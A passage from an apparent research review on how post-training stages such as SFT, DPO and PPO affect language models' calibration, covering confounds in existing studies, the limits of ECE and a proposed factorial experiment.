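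Giving each stage the same learning rate and number of updates would not fully separate their effects, because the same settings can change a model by very different amounts. When Huang and colleagues ran DPO with identical settings on two datasets, the margin on the training data peaked at 36.7 with UltraFeedback and 9.0 with HH-RLHF.

β values can't be compared directly across papers either, because some versions of DPO average the log-probability over the tokens of a response. The DPO runs in *WildTrace* used a β of 5, while Huang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.20. In ordinary DPO, the amplification formula implies that a β of 5 should flatten preferences instead of sharpening them. In a version that averages over tokens, a β of 5 for a 200-token response is equivalent to 0.025 in ordinary DPO, which allows stronger sharpening than any value Huang and colleagues tried.

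In PPO, the effect of the penalty also depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that lowering β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but that β could be set lower with a 70-billion-parameter one. Mukobi and colleagues varied the penalty in their RLHF runs and got the best average reward, −1.85, at a coefficient of 0.2. The reward fell to −2.86 with no penalty, because training became unstable, and to −2.13 at 0.4. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't always improve optimization. The results reported for these PPO experiments are rewards and task performance, so they don't show how the penalty affects calibration. The DPO runs in which calibration error rose as β fell remain the closest test.

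The amount of training also depends on how many of the model's weights can change. Like Zhu and colleagues, Mukobi and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, using rank-4 adapters on two weight matrices per layer. These adapters have about 2.1 million trainable parameters, while the model has nearly 7 billion parameters. Training all the weights with PPO could have a larger effect.

The choice of stopping point can matter even within one stage. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence scores rank outputs by quality, fell by as much as 0.290 between one epoch of SFT and the next. It was worse at the last epoch than at the first in 110 of 216 cases, but only two of these declines were statistically significant. A released checkpoint is one stopping point from one run, so a difference between two checkpoints may partly reflect when the developer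 stopped training.

### When a change in accuracy moves the calibration error

Even a well-matched experiment can mislead if it reports only ECE. Suppose a model gives all its answers a confidence of 0.90 and gets 60 per cent right, so its ECE is 0.30. Three training runs could then produce these results:

| Result of training | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
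| Only accuracy rises | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Both rise | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Only accuracy falls | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In the second row, ECE halves although the model's confidence doesn't change. The third row resembles Damani and colleagues' RLVR result on HotpotQA, where ECE fell although stated confidence rose. A lower ECE helps a user who relies on the probabilities, but it doesn't show that training made the model more cautious.

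Higher accuracy can also raise ECE by making a well-calibrated model underconfident. A study of overconfidence should therefore report both ECE and average confidence minus accuracy, whose sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average.

Accuracy explains much of one apparent difference between preference methods. Huang and colleagues compared DPO with SimPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and pushes the preferred one ahead by a fixed margin. Both runs started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained for one epoch on 3,000 preference pairs:

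| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 0.357 | 83.5% |
| DPO | 47.1% | 0.378 | 84.9% |
| SimPO | 45.4% | 0.390 | 84.4% |

As before, the last column estimates confidence as accuracy plus ECE. SimPO increased ECE more than DPO did. But its estimated confidence rose slightly less, and most of its increase in ECE came from lower accuracy. The paper attributes SimPO's poor result to the missing reference model. On these figures, its absence mainly lowered accuracy.

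Researchers could separate the effects further by comparing two checkpoints only on questions where both give the same answer. Accuracy on those questions can't change, so any change in the gap between confidence and accuracy must come from confidence. This would show directly whether a stage had made the model more confident in those answers, but the results would not represent the whole test, because a model is likely to keep its answer on easier questions.

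### An experiment that could separate the stages

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the treatments, would deal with most of these problems. In its simplest form, researchers take one base model and make four versions: no further training, SFT only, preference optimization only, and SFT followed by preference optimization. If G is average confidence minus accuracy on an unseen test, the dependence on order is

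I = (G_both − G_SFT) − (G_pref − G_base).

The first bracket is the effect of preference optimization after SFT, and the second is its effect on the base model. We can usually measure only the first from a checkpoint sequence. If I is zero, preference optimization changes the gap by the same amount with or without SFT. In the example where either stage alone would raise the gap to 0.12, I is 0.02 − 0.10, or −0.08, so preference optimization adds much less to the gap after SFT than it would have on its own.

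Mukobi and colleagues' experiment has all four versions, although their error measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The same calculation gives 0.0021 − (−0.0050), or 0.0071, which is larger than the effect of RLHF from either starting point. This result can't settle the question, because RLHF raised the reward much less from the base model than from the other starting point.

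A better comparison would use matched data and vary the amount of training. SFT and DPO could use the same prompts, with SFT training on the preferred responses and DPO on the preferred and rejected pairs. The experiment would also add a control missing from the Zephyr comparison, further cross-entropy training on the preferred responses for as many updates as DPO receives. It would test three amounts of DPO and three of the control from each of three starting points (no SFT, light SFT and heavy SFT). Including the starting points without further training, this gives 21 combinations, or about 60 models with three random seeds.

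Equal settings don't guarantee equal doses, so the researchers would also need to measure how far each model had moved from the base model. One way is to calculate each model's KL divergence from the base model on a fixed set of ordinary text, then compare SFT and DPO models with the same divergence. Two models can move equally far in different directions, so the doses still wouldn't be identical in every respect, but the comparison would at least show whether DPO harms calibration more than SFT for the same overall change.

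Every version should get the same solved examples in its prompt. The tests should include both tasks from the training data and unseen ones, in multiple-choice and short free-answer formats. Checking that a task is unseen is easier when the training data are public. Huang and colleagues compared their test questions with their 3,000 preference pairs and found only one overlap, but that check doesn't cover the much larger datasets used to train their starting models.

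Existing studies cover the combinations unevenly:

| Part of the experiment | Closest existing evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | Label-smoothing experiments on several base models | No preference optimization to compare |
| Preference optimization only | Mukobi and colleagues | RLHF barely raised the reward |
| SFT, then preference optimization | The Tulu 3 and Zephyr sequences | Data and dose change with the method |
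| Cross-entropy control after SFT | SuperHF from the instruction-tuned model | The penalty and learning rate also differ from RLHF |
| Several doses of DPO | Huang and colleagues | The main runs start from an overconfident chat model |
| Trained and held-out tests | Yaldiz and colleagues | SFT and GRPO only, from an overconfident model |

Huang and colleagues ran what they call a factorial comparison, with two model families, two starting points in each (neither a base model) and two forms of DPO. After one epoch of ordinary DPO, Mistral 7B had an ECE of 0.224 starting from an SFT model and 0.282 starting from the official chat model. The table gives no ECE for the two models before DPO, so these figures don't show which model's calibration DPO worsened more.

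### Whether the results hold for larger models

The stage-by-stage comparisons discussed so far all use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The GPT-4 plots and the early experiment by Kadavath and colleagues suggest that post-training can harm calibration in much larger models too.

Larger base models tend to be better calibrated. Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on MMLU. All of them scored close to chance, but calibration error fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident. The researchers found the same steady improvement in FLAN-T5, a family trained with instruction tuning but not preference optimization. Overconfidence after instruction tuning might therefore be milder in larger models.

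Larger finished chat models can be better calibrated almost entirely because they are more accurate. On HellaSwag, Xie and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.357 for Gemma 3 4B, which was 63 per cent accurate, and 0.181 for Gemma 3 12B, which was 80 per cent accurate. Both models therefore had an average confidence of roughly 98 or 99 per cent. Qwen3 shows the same pattern between 4 and 30 billion parameters. A harder test could make the larger models look just as overconfident as the smaller ones.

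Open checkpoints now make a larger test possible. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and a similar sequence for OLMo 3.1 32B. Researchers could use these models to see whether the contributions of SFT and DPO to overconfidence change with model size.

The four sizes of OLMo 2 did not all receive the same SFT data, however. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the 7B and 13B models trained on a mix of 939,344 prompts, and the 1B and 32B models on a filtered mix of 866,138. To filter some of the synthetic mathematics problems, the developers sampled five solutions to each and kept the problem only if a majority agreed on the answer. This reduced the number of wrong answers in the demonstrations, which could affect calibration. Comparisons between model sizes therefore keep the SFT mix constant only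 if they pair 7B with 13B or 1B with 32B.
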